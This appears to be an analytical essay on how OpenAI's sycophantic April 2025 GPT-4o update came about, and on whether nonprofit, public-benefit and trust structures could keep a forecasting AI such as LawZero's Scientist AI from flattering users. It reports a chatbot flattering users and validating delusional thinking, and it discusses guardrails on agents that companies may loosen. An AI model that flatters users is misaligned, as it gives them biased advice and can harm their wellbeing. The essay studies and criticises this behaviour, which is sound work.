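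In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* how this version was chosen, drawing on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. They kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

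The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. Soon afterwards, a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

### What came through training and what through release

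After the rollback, OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to training, where they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Training produced the flattering candidate, HH, but it reached the public because the company preferred it to the other candidates and set aside its testers' objections. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

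The two steps also made each other worse. Training on thumbs-up ratings made the model more flattering, and the flattery then improved its A/B test results, because the test also measured what users liked. A release test can't catch an error in the training reward if both measure the same thing.

OpenAI's accounts contain no figures for how much each step contributed. However, the reward that OpenAI added in April can't explain all of the flattery. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and one of them was GG, the late-March version that the company went back to. OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because it was better at mathematics, science and coding, so sycophancy was not the deciding factor even in the correction.

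A rule against training on user ratings would have removed the thumbs reward, but OpenAI could still have released the most flattering of the remaining candidates. Excluding A/B results from the release decision would have made the testers' objection harder to dismiss, but HH would still have been available. Someone would also have needed the authority to enforce either rule against the product team.

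OpenAI's safety researchers also lacked that authority. In late 2024, they and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them. The researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

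### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. It also said that problems with model behavior would block a launch even when A/B results looked good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

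In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message came with the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily users. The same month, Altman announced that the serious mental health issues had been mitigated and that ChatGPT could be a friend again. By late November, customers could choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

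OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a reasonable defense of the metric in general, but HH scored well on it in April, and the company had by then acknowledged that HH was a mistake.

Altman then declared a "code red" in December, with a memo asking for improvements that included more personalization, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). Personalization has also been linked to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models nearly 3,300 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came directly before the message. A long analytical text in the same place slightly reduced agreement,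 so the extra length was not the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect.

Measurements like these can go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each and found that behavior at the same access point reversed completely within two months. An outside evaluator who finds little sycophancy in a chatbot therefore can't assume that users will see the same behavior later in the year.

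GPT-4o stayed available to some users until February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. Users who had become attached to it objected again.

### Does the market correct flattery?

A company might argue that it needs no firewall, because people dislike flattery once they recognize it and will leave a product that flatters them. The April episode gives this argument some support. OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once, and the company reversed the update within days without a regulator or outside board having to step in. It wrote openly about its mistake, and its next major model was less sycophantic.

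The users who complained were not typical of OpenAI's A/B test group, which had liked HH and come back to it more often. After the rollback, customers got GG, which was also sycophantic and remained the default for months. When OpenAI then released a model that flattered less, users who preferred the earlier one complained, and by October the company saw the new model as a competitive weakness. Users also protested GPT-4o's retirement. Their attachment doesn't prove that they valued its flattery in particular, since they may also have missed its style or familiarity. Still, a company can lose goodwill by removing a flattering model as well as by releasing one.

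People can recognize flattery and still be drawn to it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports this among people who used chatbots for emotional support, several of whom called theirs a "yes-man". One wished that the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more", so there is some demand for a system that disagrees. Flattery may also make the alternatives less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people's interactions with other people suffered over time, which would make an honest friend less able to compete with a chatbot.

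Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, since users prefer the behavior that harms them. Their experiments covered single sessions, and OpenAI's A/B test was also short, so flattery may still lose customers over several years. OpenAI assumes something like this in promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A moderate bias in a predictor is a greater difficulty than obvious flattery because users can almost never detect it. Anyone could see that ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe was absurd, but an estimate of 0.25 where the evidence supports 0.20 looks reasonable, and the founder has only one company to judge it by. To detect that bias, someone would need about 250 forecasts of 25% for companies whose true chance was 20%, each with a known result after three years. Only then would the gap reach two standard errors, a common threshold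 for ruling out chance. An investor who buys hundreds of forecasts might detect the bias this way and switch to a more accurate supplier. Most founders could not, so a market made up of founders would at best correct crude flattery.

### What one episode can show about a predictor

The GPT-4o episode is a single case, known from the company's own accounts and from employees who spoke to reporters. It can't show how often such things happen. It also doesn't test the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, because their rules would have forbidden both the thumbs reward and using A/B results to choose a version. If LawZero trained a predictor by those rules and it still flattered founders, the cause would have to be something else, such as biased data.

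The episode is more informative about the organizations that own models. OpenAI had a written principle against sycophancy and a team that noticed the problem before launch. But it had no test for the principle, and the team could object to the release but not stop it. This could happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot. An organization that ran a predictor as a consumer product could end up in the same situation, with user data favoring a release and a few specialists uneasy about it.

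Those specialists would have one advantage over OpenAI's testers, who could only report that HH felt wrong. A predictor's answers are numbers, so for questions that resolve within days or weeks, such as next week's weather or this month's sales figures, the specialists could show before a release that the estimates had drifted upwards. They would then have their own measurement to weigh against the A/B results. A question like the founder's takes three years to resolve, so they too could only report that the answer felt slightly off.

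## What can a charter or a legal form hold in place?

The testers who distrusted OpenAI's April 2025 update could object to it but had no power to stop it. Legal forms and charters allocate that kind of power by settling who appoints an organization's leaders, who can overrule them and who can take them to court. But the decisions that matter for a predictor are small and technical: what the training rewards, which version the company releases, and what targets the staff have. Legally binding documents rarely cover these decisions, and although a published charter can cover them all, usually nobody can enforce it.

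### The nonprofit and its assets

An American nonprofit may make a profit, but it can't distribute that profit to the people who control it. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), Hwang and Lund explain that its managers can receive only salaries, benefits and limited performance pay. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose.

The law also ties a nonprofit's assets to its purpose. Chan Loui and Horwitz write in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that a nonprofit can abandon the purpose governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that it must receive fair market value for what it gives up. The fair-price requirement protects the charity's wealth more than its work. If a nonprofit sold its predictor to a chatbot company at a fair price, it would still have money for its mission, but the buyer could immediately start training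 the predictor on user ratings.

Few people can enforce any of this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue. A founder who received a flattering estimate could not sue. Hwang and Lund add that attorneys general generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely.

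State attorneys general sometimes intervene in large, visible deals. In the early 2000s, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey considered selling its stake to protect the funding of the school it supports. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, the local community protested, and the state stepped in to block the sale. An attorney general would be much less likely to notice that a nonprofit had raised the weight on approval in its predictor's training from 0 to 0.04.

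### Does the ban on distributing profits earn trust?

The best-known argument for trusting nonprofits comes from Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Markets serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, agree on clear terms and check that they got what they paid for. When buyers can't do this, which Hansmann called contract failure, a seller can cut quality and keep the savings. In a nursing home, for example, patients may be too frail to judge their care or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. The managers of a nonprofit home can't distribute the savings from worse care as profit, so they have less reason to let care get worse. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might be less efficient, but thought this protection was sometimes worth the lost efficiency.

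The argument seems to fit a predictor well, because a founder can't tell a moderately flattering estimate from an honest one. But the predictor is in one respect a harder case than the nursing home. Patients would presumably object to bad care if they could see it, whereas the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering adviser higher. So a seller of forecasts could lose customers by being honest. A ban on distributing profits keeps owners from getting rich from flattery, but a nonprofit that depends on subscriptions still needs those customers.

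*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects Hansmann's argument altogether. It holds that comparing how much nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating is a mistake, because each manager considers only whether they would gain at all. Nonprofit managers can't take the savings from cheating as dividends, but they can take them as higher pay or an easier job, so the paper concludes that both kinds of provider will cheat. It adds that the nonprofit form doesn't identify honest providers, since dishonest ones can adopt it at least as cheaply.

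This theoretical argument treats cheating as a way to save effort and money. Flattery doesn't always save effort, since a developer has to collect ratings and train on them. A nonprofit that cuts corners might be more likely to build a predictor that neglects evidence than one that flatters. But the cheapest way to build a predictor is probably to adapt an existing chatbot, and the predictor would then inherit the chatbot's tendency to flatter.

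Managers can also want things other than money, such as prestige or a larger staff and budget. Nonprofits generally put their surplus back into the organization, so more users can bring managers all of these. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), Ellman distinguished nonprofits built to satisfy donors from those built to satisfy customers. A nonprofit predictor that sells subscriptions to founders has a reason to please founders. If a foundation that fights a disease pays for the predictor instead, its developers may find that the foundation welcomes high estimates of the disease's spread more than low ones.

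The evidence from existing nonprofits is mixed. Hwang and Lund report that only 1,214 of 6,093 American hospitals are for-profit, as one would expect from Hansmann's theory. But nonprofits also control makers of beer, chocolate and furniture, which customers can judge for themselves, and Hansmann has since acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain such companies. Neither fact shows how often nonprofits give customers unwelcome information. The ban on distributing profits does remove one strong motive for flattery, so there is reason to trust a nonprofit predictor somewhat more, but its answers still need checking.

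### A nonprofit that controls a company

A nonprofit that needs investors can place the business in a for-profit subsidiary and keep control. It may own the whole subsidiary, or own a minority of the shares but most of the votes, as the Hershey trust does. The nonprofit can then replace the subsidiary's directors, and through them it could forbid training on user ratings. But it might not use that power. Hwang and Lund mention the Pierre Fabre Foundation, which owns most of a French consumer goods company and takes no direct part in running it.

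Some of these arrangements have lasted for generations. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter give a reason not to expect the same of AI companies. They argue that the missions of the Hershey trust and of the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk are closely aligned with investors' interests, so the two seldom seriously conflict. If flattery sells, a truth-seeking predictor's mission conflicts with the interests of the company's investors whenever the company chooses a version to release.

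The membership of the nonprofit's board therefore matters. Eldar and Orberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, argue that the law should put less weight on a nonprofit's independence from its founders or donors than on its independence from investors in the subsidiary. This seems right for a predictor funded by investors, but a nonprofit that depends on donations would also need protection from its donors.

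A company can also limit what investors may earn. OpenAI's investors agreed to a cap of up to 100 times their investment. With a cap of 100 times, someone who put in $10 million would profit from growth until the payout reached $1 billion. If an honest predictor would return 10 times the investment and a flattering one 20 times, that cap would not weaken the investor's preference for the flattering one. A cap of five times would remove the preference, but it would also make money harder to raise. Caps are also contracts, so the company and its investors can usually renegotiate them.

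*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, which gives them a reason to oppose such a move. For a predictor, the contract could define abandonment as training on user approval. The main obstacle is that few lenders are willing to accept such terms.

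### The public benefit corporation

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation (Delaware Code, *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*). Users are presumably among the people affected, but the statute gives them no right to sue over how directors balance these interests.

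Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can do that. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a $2 billion stake. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Shareholders with a stake of either size would have little reason to object to the predictor's popularity.

Those who do sue face another obstacle, because the law treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case in which the court first applied this rule, on July 29, 2026. A PBC that needed capital had accepted a financing deal that would raise two investors' ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other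 shareholders sued, mainly because they thought the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer. The court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control of the company, and it dismissed the claims.

The plaintiffs had complained about money, so the court has yet to rule on a claim that a PBC neglected its public benefit, but the same rule would apply to one. Suppose the directors read a report that a new version of the predictor overstates success by five points, discuss it, and release the version anyway because the company needs the revenue. A court would probably not interfere, and it would probably protect them just as well if they withheld the version and lost the revenue. Gadinis (2026) writes of AI companies' legal structures in general that form "widens the freedom to choose" but "never guarantees the choice".

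Founders can use the certificate of incorporation to give directors a primary duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain, an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, points out that PBC directors have no such duty unless the certificate creates one. The statute requires a report to shareholders at least every two years, with objectives, standards and facts about progress. The certificate can require that these reports be public and certified by a third party. A predictor company could use it to commit to publishing an outsider's calibration results. Without such a commitment, the board chooses the standards and could pick customer satisfaction.

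The certificate can be amended. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers of public benefit corporations, but the current edition doesn't, so the ordinary rule applies. The board proposes an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. In a company without other protections, the people who would profit from deleting the mission can therefore delete it.

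### Trustees who choose the directors

A trust can take some of that power away from investors. The company issues a special class of shares with the right to elect some or most of its directors, and gives those shares to trustees who have no financial stake. Anthropic has such a trust, set up as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. With no beneficiaries to sue careless trustees, the trust's founding document has to give someone else that right. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that at Anthropic, the company and sufficiently large groups of shareholders have the right to sue. They might sue trustees who cost them money, but probably not trustees who allow a profitable product that flatters its users.

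Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors and they don't. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, Unilever and the board settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

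Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with such guardians and such a sharp built-in conflict, too few to show how often they fail. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the case suggests that guardians with a broad mission can start a dispute and lose it. A predictor's guardians could have a much narrower job, such as holding back any version that fails a calibration test, which would leave less room to dispute what the mission requires.

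Investors can also insist on the right to remove guardians' power. At Anthropic, a supermajority of shareholders can do this to the trustees. Fried and Reiter see this right as sensible protection for investors, but concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little.

### Staff who own shares

All these arrangements restrain shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that in AI companies, shareholders may be the wrong people to restrain. Start-ups partly pay scarce engineers, and sometimes suppliers of computing power, in shares. These engineers and suppliers want profit as much as any investor does, and they can cripple the company by leaving. A board that rejected a popular version of the predictor might therefore face a revolt by the staff who built it.

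The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on safety results, typically measured over three years. Of all the instruments here, this one comes closest to staff targets. A predictor company could tie the number of shares to calibration, and the founder's forecast also takes three years to resolve. But whoever measures calibration would control everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests an outside referee. Each share would also still be worth more if flattery brought in more customers. A nonprofit avoids this problem because it has no shares to give, but it may then struggle to hire.

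### A charter that nobody can enforce

An organization can also publish its principles. Chan Loui contrasts a well-intentioned promise between friends with a nonprofit's legal purpose, which is a binding commitment to the public. A charter on a company's website is closer to the promise. Usually nobody can sue over it and the leadership can edit it at any time, unless its wording also appears in a contract or certificate, or misleads customers badly enough to break consumer law.

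That freedom makes such charters easy to write in detail. Founders would hesitate to ban A/B testing in a certificate of incorporation, where a mistake is slow to correct, but they can quickly post a ban on a website. Hwang and Lund also argue that a sincere purpose can guide managers, motivate employees and give outsiders a standard to hold the organization to. They think sincerity depends on a willingness to give up profit. Employees who joined for the mission may well protest when management ignores it, though perhaps less strongly if they own shares.

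| Instrument | How it bears on rewards, releases and targets | What would bring it closer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Ties assets to a purpose, usually a broad one | A purpose that names accurate forecasts |
| Nonprofit control of a company | Parent can replace the directors who oversee all three | A right to approve each release |
| Capped returns | Weakens investors' interest in growth, but only above the cap | A cap low enough to matter |
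| Public benefit corporation | Lets directors put accuracy before revenue | A certificate that requires public, outside calibration tests |
| Trust that elects directors | Trustees choose the people who choose the managers | Access to training and release records |
| Published charter | Can name all three directly | The same wording in a binding document |

### Four questions for each case

Several AI companies have used these instruments, and their histories are easier to compare if we put the same questions to each:

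1. What did the organization promise? A company can flatter its users for years without clearly breaking a promise to benefit humanity. It can't train on thumbs-up ratings without breaking a promise not to.
2. Who could enforce the promise, and who could amend it? If the same people could do both, and stood to gain from a weaker promise, it depended on their goodwill.
3. What pressure came? A promise that never cost anything tells us little about how strong it was. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement looked stable for two decades before the dispute over the license.
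4. Did the model's answers change? Public records mostly cover boards, votes and lawsuits, and these can be a poor guide to what users received. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when the company released its flattering update.

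## What does LawZero's structure keep out?

LawZero comes closest so far to a real test of the nonprofit firewall. It has no shareholders and no consumer product, so it has no thumbs-up ratings to train on and no return visits to compare. But it depends on funders, suppliers of computing power and, eventually, companies willing to use its guardrail, and any of them may care what the predictor outputs. Since September 2026 its largest backers have been the governments of Canada and Germany, even though LawZero chose its legal form partly to protect itself from governments.

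### The promise and the law behind it

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 after it was incubated at Mila, a Quebec AI institute he also founded, which is now LawZero's operating partner. According to LawZero's launch release (2025), the organization is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". The release contains no rule against training on user approval or setting up a company to sell the predictor.

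The closest thing to a rule separating the predictor from engagement incentives is the ban on consequence-dependent training in Scientist AI's specification. But the researchers could replace that specification without giving anyone grounds to sue.

A binding rule would have to be in LawZero's articles, the legal document that sets out a nonprofit's purpose, or in its bylaws. The launch release doesn't quote either document. Members of a Canadian nonprofit vote much as a company's shareholders do, but have no claim to profits. Neither the release nor LawZero's *Team* page identifies LawZero's members.

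Under the federal Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act, a nonprofit's members elect its directors and can change the purpose in its articles with two-thirds of the votes cast. LawZero could have used Quebec's separate nonprofit law instead. Some nonprofits make their directors the only members. If LawZero's six directors were its only members under the federal law, four of them could rewrite its purpose. If Mila or Bengio were the only member, that member could rewrite it alone.

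The same law protects a nonprofit's assets when it closes. An organization that receives more than C$10,000 a year from public donations or government grants must state in its articles that any assets left after its debts are paid will go to registered charities or similar bodies. If the law applies to LawZero, its directors can't close it and keep the remaining assets, including its computers. An operating nonprofit can still own shares in a company, though, and that company could sell the predictor to founders by subscription.

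Articles can also forbid particular activities, and removing such a ban takes the same two-thirds vote. LawZero could use its articles to ban training on user ratings, or owning a company that trains on them. Federal nonprofits file their articles with the government, so anyone could request a copy and check for the ban.

### A board for political decisions

LawZero (2026) announced seven appointments to its board and a Global Advisory Council in January, seven months after its launch. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Other directors include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

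LawZero's board has six members, according to *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, its announcement that Ardern was joining the council alongside Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. Council members are volunteers, so they have no salary to lose by disagreeing with Bengio, but they probably have little time to look into how LawZero trains its models.

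Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio wants the board's help with decisions that "are not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to share the research. Bengio worries that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" if the wrong people used it for political ends. The board is supposed to keep the mission tied to democratic values and human rights.

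A lawyer, a historian and the founder of a charity seem well suited to that job, but they would be less likely to notice that a team had picked the checkpoint its partners liked best. The team page also lists outside researchers who could notice this, including the heads of METR and Transluce, which both test AI models, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The page doesn't describe them as having any power over training or releases.

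Eldar and Orberg propose testing whether a board is independent from investors. LawZero's board does well on this test because LawZero has no investors. Its independence from donors is harder to judge. None of the directors named here obviously represents a donor, but all of them presumably want LawZero to have enough money.

### Numbers that a research lab can chase

Engagement metrics have little hold on LawZero, at least until it or a partner puts the predictor into an app.

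LawZero began a fundraising campaign in early 2026, so it still has to impress donors, who generally like to see results. A lab in that position has more reason to look capable than to flatter, and a confident forecast looks more capable in a demonstration than a cautious one.

Suppose LawZero has two versions of its predictor and shows donors a forecast that will resolve within a week. The true probability is 20%. One version reports 0.20, and an overconfident version reports 0.05. The event has an 80% chance of not happening, and when it doesn't happen, the overconfident version looks better. Over many such forecasts, the accurate version has a lower average squared error (0.16 against 0.18), but a donor who sees one demonstration will usually prefer the wrong version. Choosing between them on fixed data, as the specification requires, would avoid this mistake.

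Benchmarks carry a similar risk. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). An organization that builds both a system and its tests can drift toward tests the system passes, even if no one intends to cheat. Outsiders can reduce this risk by running the benchmarks on other systems and writing their own tests.

### Donors and chipmakers

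LawZero's initial donations reportedly totaled US$30 million, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The Gates grant, of undisclosed size, brought the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA but didn't disclose its size or terms.

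| Date | Source | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Private donors | About US$30 million | Launching LawZero and its research |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed | Safety benchmarks and algorithms |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA | Undisclosed amount of computing | Training and evaluating core components |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Larger research team, computing infrastructure |

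The early donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Goldman describes the last two as funders of existential-risk work. None of them earns subscription income from LawZero, so they have no obvious interest in whether a founder likes a forecast.

LawZero's donors might care about other forecasts, such as the probability that an AI system will cause a million deaths by 2040. Donors who give because they fear such a disaster may check a low estimate more closely than a high one. If LawZero corrects only the errors they find, its estimates of AI risk will become too high. Having several donors doesn't help much if they all share that fear.

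NVIDIA, by contrast, has an interest in low estimates of AI risk. A high estimate could strengthen the case for limits on training large models, which would reduce chip sales. But NVIDIA also has a reason to want LawZero to succeed, because a good guardrail could make AI agents easier to sell. Once LawZero has received the donated computing, the donation gives NVIDIA little leverage unless LawZero hopes for another.

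Computing power also affects accuracy. The fallback argument in Bengio and colleagues' safety paper holds only if there is enough of it to bring the predictor close to the posterior. A supplier could therefore make the predictor less reliable by withdrawing, even if it had no interest in the predictor's answers. LawZero's arrangement with two Canadian data-center companies, Hypertec and 5C, should reduce its dependence on gifts from chipmakers. Mila, LawZero's incubator, also has a partnership with both companies, though that isn't evidence of improper influence.

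### Money from two governments

In February 2026, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, and their declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero couldn't say at the time how much funding it was seeking.

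The two governments announced the money on 16 September. In the headline of its release, LawZero (2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" C$300 million, so the amount paid could be lower. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reports that it will pay for a larger international research team and high-capacity computing, part of it in Canada, and that LawZero also plans an office in Berlin. Fortin doesn't mention any conditions on the funding.

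If LawZero receives the full C$300 million (more than US$200 million) from the two governments, they will have supplied about 85% of the combined total of that money and the roughly US$35 million LawZero had raised by August 2025. LawZero could then hardly be insulated from them financially. Its daily research may still be independent, but that depends on terms such as who decides when each payment is due, and on what grounds.

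These governments want more than truthful forecasts for their money. The February announcement mentions reducing "strategic technology dependencies" and shared economic benefit. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises support for Canadian champions and for AI "built and governed on Canadian terms". *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that Solomon used almost the same words about LawZero. LawZero's own stated aim is to develop AI as a global public good.

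These aims are often compatible. Computers in Canada can run a predictor that serves everyone, and they make LawZero less dependent on foreign cloud companies. The aims would conflict if LawZero wanted to give the finished predictor to researchers everywhere and the Canadian government preferred to keep it for Canadian and German companies. The board is responsible for preventing "a tool of domination", but in such a case it would have to refuse LawZero's main funders.

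Governments may also dislike particular answers. Suppose our founder's company is one of the champions that Ottawa supports, and a journalist asks the predictor about its prospects. An estimate of 0.20 would embarrass the minister who approved the subsidy. An official couldn't easily change the number, but could suggest that the predictor not answer questions about named companies. LawZero might agree, since the rule sounds cautious. This wouldn't corrupt the training, but the public would lose answers on the subjects where an independent source is most useful.

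There is a reasonable case for accepting the money anyway. Most governments don't need LawZero to have millions of happy users, and a guardrail that approved dangerous actions would do them no good. One minister would also find it harder to steer two funders than one, at least when the funders disagree. LawZero has replaced commercial pressure, which would affect nearly every answer, with political pressure, which would probably affect a few. This looks like a good trade for the founder's forecast, but less clearly so for forecasts about public policy.

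### Companies that adopt the guardrail

LawZero hopes its technology will eventually serve as a guardrail for other advanced models. The institutions using it, whether or not they paid, would mostly be companies that make money when their agents complete tasks, and the guardrail would sometimes stop those agents.

Suppose a company's agent proposes 100,000 actions a day. For 1,000 of these, the guardrail estimates a chance of harm between 1% and 5%, with an average of 2%. If it blocks everything above 1%, it stops all 1,000. About 980 of them would have been harmless, and about 20 would have done damage. The company sees 1,000 unfinished tasks but not the roughly 20 harms that blocking prevented, so it could easily conclude that the guardrail is a nuisance.

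The company could then raise the threshold to 5%. All 1,000 actions would go ahead, and about 20 of them would do harm each day, even though LawZero's predictor would be as honest as before. LawZero's nonprofit status gives it no control over the threshold. It would need a contract or a regulator to keep the threshold fixed.

Instead of changing the setting, the company could complain to LawZero that the estimates are too high. The design offers some protection against this. The specification bars LawZero from rewarding the predictor for fewer complaints, and contextualization records each complaint in the data as a claim by an interested party. Unlike a commercial supplier of guardrails, LawZero also has no sales to lose by refusing to lower the estimates.

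LawZero could still lose users, because companies can decline its guardrail, switch to a more lenient one or build their own. The guardrail protects people only if companies adopt it, and staff who joined LawZero to reduce the dangers of AI may find this a stronger reason to compromise than money. If LawZero measured its success by how many companies use the guardrail, its staff would feel pressure to raise that number, much as OpenAI's staff did with daily active users.

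### Bengio's case for staying outside the companies

Bengio has talked with leaders at the major AI companies and says many of them share these worries about AI. In his account, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they can do good only if they stay at the frontier. Competition then pushes them to build ever more powerful systems, and they come to see their work as inherently beneficial. Bengio calls this motivated cognition, a tendency to avoid thoughts that threaten one's self-image.

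If this is right, a company's good intentions are a weak safeguard. Managers who sincerely believe their product helps people will tend to read high usage as proof. They will also be slow to accept that it flatters users, because that would mean admitting responsibility for harm. A nonprofit outside the race removes part of the motive for denial, because its staff have no shares that would lose value if they admitted a mistake.

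However, Bengio's own experience weakens the argument for the legal form. Bengio describes the same avoidance in their years of AI research, until they began to think about their children's future. Bengio was a university professor, so working outside the big AI companies didn't prevent it. Scientists also have reputations and favorite ideas to protect.

LawZero's favorite idea is Scientist AI. Bengio has become more optimistic "by a big margin" and is very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, though Goldman notes that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share this view. Bengio's confidence may be justified, but if an experiment showed that the predictor flattered people or misjudged harm, LawZero's staff would have strong personal reasons to look for a flaw in it. The best protection against this bias is to let people with no stake in the idea run the tests.

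The organization also depends heavily on its founder. Bengio leads the research, sits on the board and founded the institute that incubated LawZero, and many of LawZero's researchers have connections to that institute. Bengio's reputation presumably helped attract the donors and both governments. Eitel, who chairs the board, and Sam Ramadori, the co-president and executive director, provide some counterweight. It is unclear whether the board could overrule Bengio on a scientific question, or would want to. A successor with other priorities could change the research plan more easily than they could change the articles.

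### Is it large enough to matter?

LawZero had just over 15 researchers at its launch and plans to grow to more than 200 staff. Even C$300 million is small next to the revenue of the companies whose agents it hopes to check. The leading AI companies take in about that much in a day, at the revenue rate the United Nations' scientific panel reports for 2026.

The gap could affect safety as well as speed. A guardrail has to model an agent's plan well enough to predict how it might do harm, and a predictor much less capable than the agent may miss the harm or give uncertain predictions about almost everything. LawZero saves money by not running a service for hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has shown how much computing a predictor would need to keep up with the strongest agents, so it is unclear whether the savings are large enough.

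A shortage of money would also test the firewall. LawZero could use less computing power by building on an existing language model, which the specification allows only in experiments. It could also raise capital through a commercial subsidiary, as OpenAI did after starting as a nonprofit. Either step could seem necessary to the mission. Government funding makes both less urgent for now, which is perhaps the best argument for having accepted it.

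### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's main results so far are theoretical, including the training specification and the safety argument. The July 2026 NVIDIA announcement describes training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI at scale. There is still no finished predictor whose calibration outsiders could check, and no record of what LawZero does when a funder or partner dislikes an answer. Its structure has so far faced pressure from fundraising, but not from users.

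## Did OpenAI's nonprofit control and charter hold?

Like LawZero, OpenAI began as a nonprofit research group with no shareholders and no product, and Yoshua Bengio was one of its first advisers. Eleven years later, a nonprofit still appoints the directors of the company that runs ChatGPT. But that company has investors with no limit on their returns, it shows advertisements to users, and its directors are required to put the mission ahead of profit only in safety and security decisions. OpenAI kept a weaker form of nonprofit control but lost its original freedom from financial pressure. Neither seems to have much influenced how agreeable ChatGPT became.

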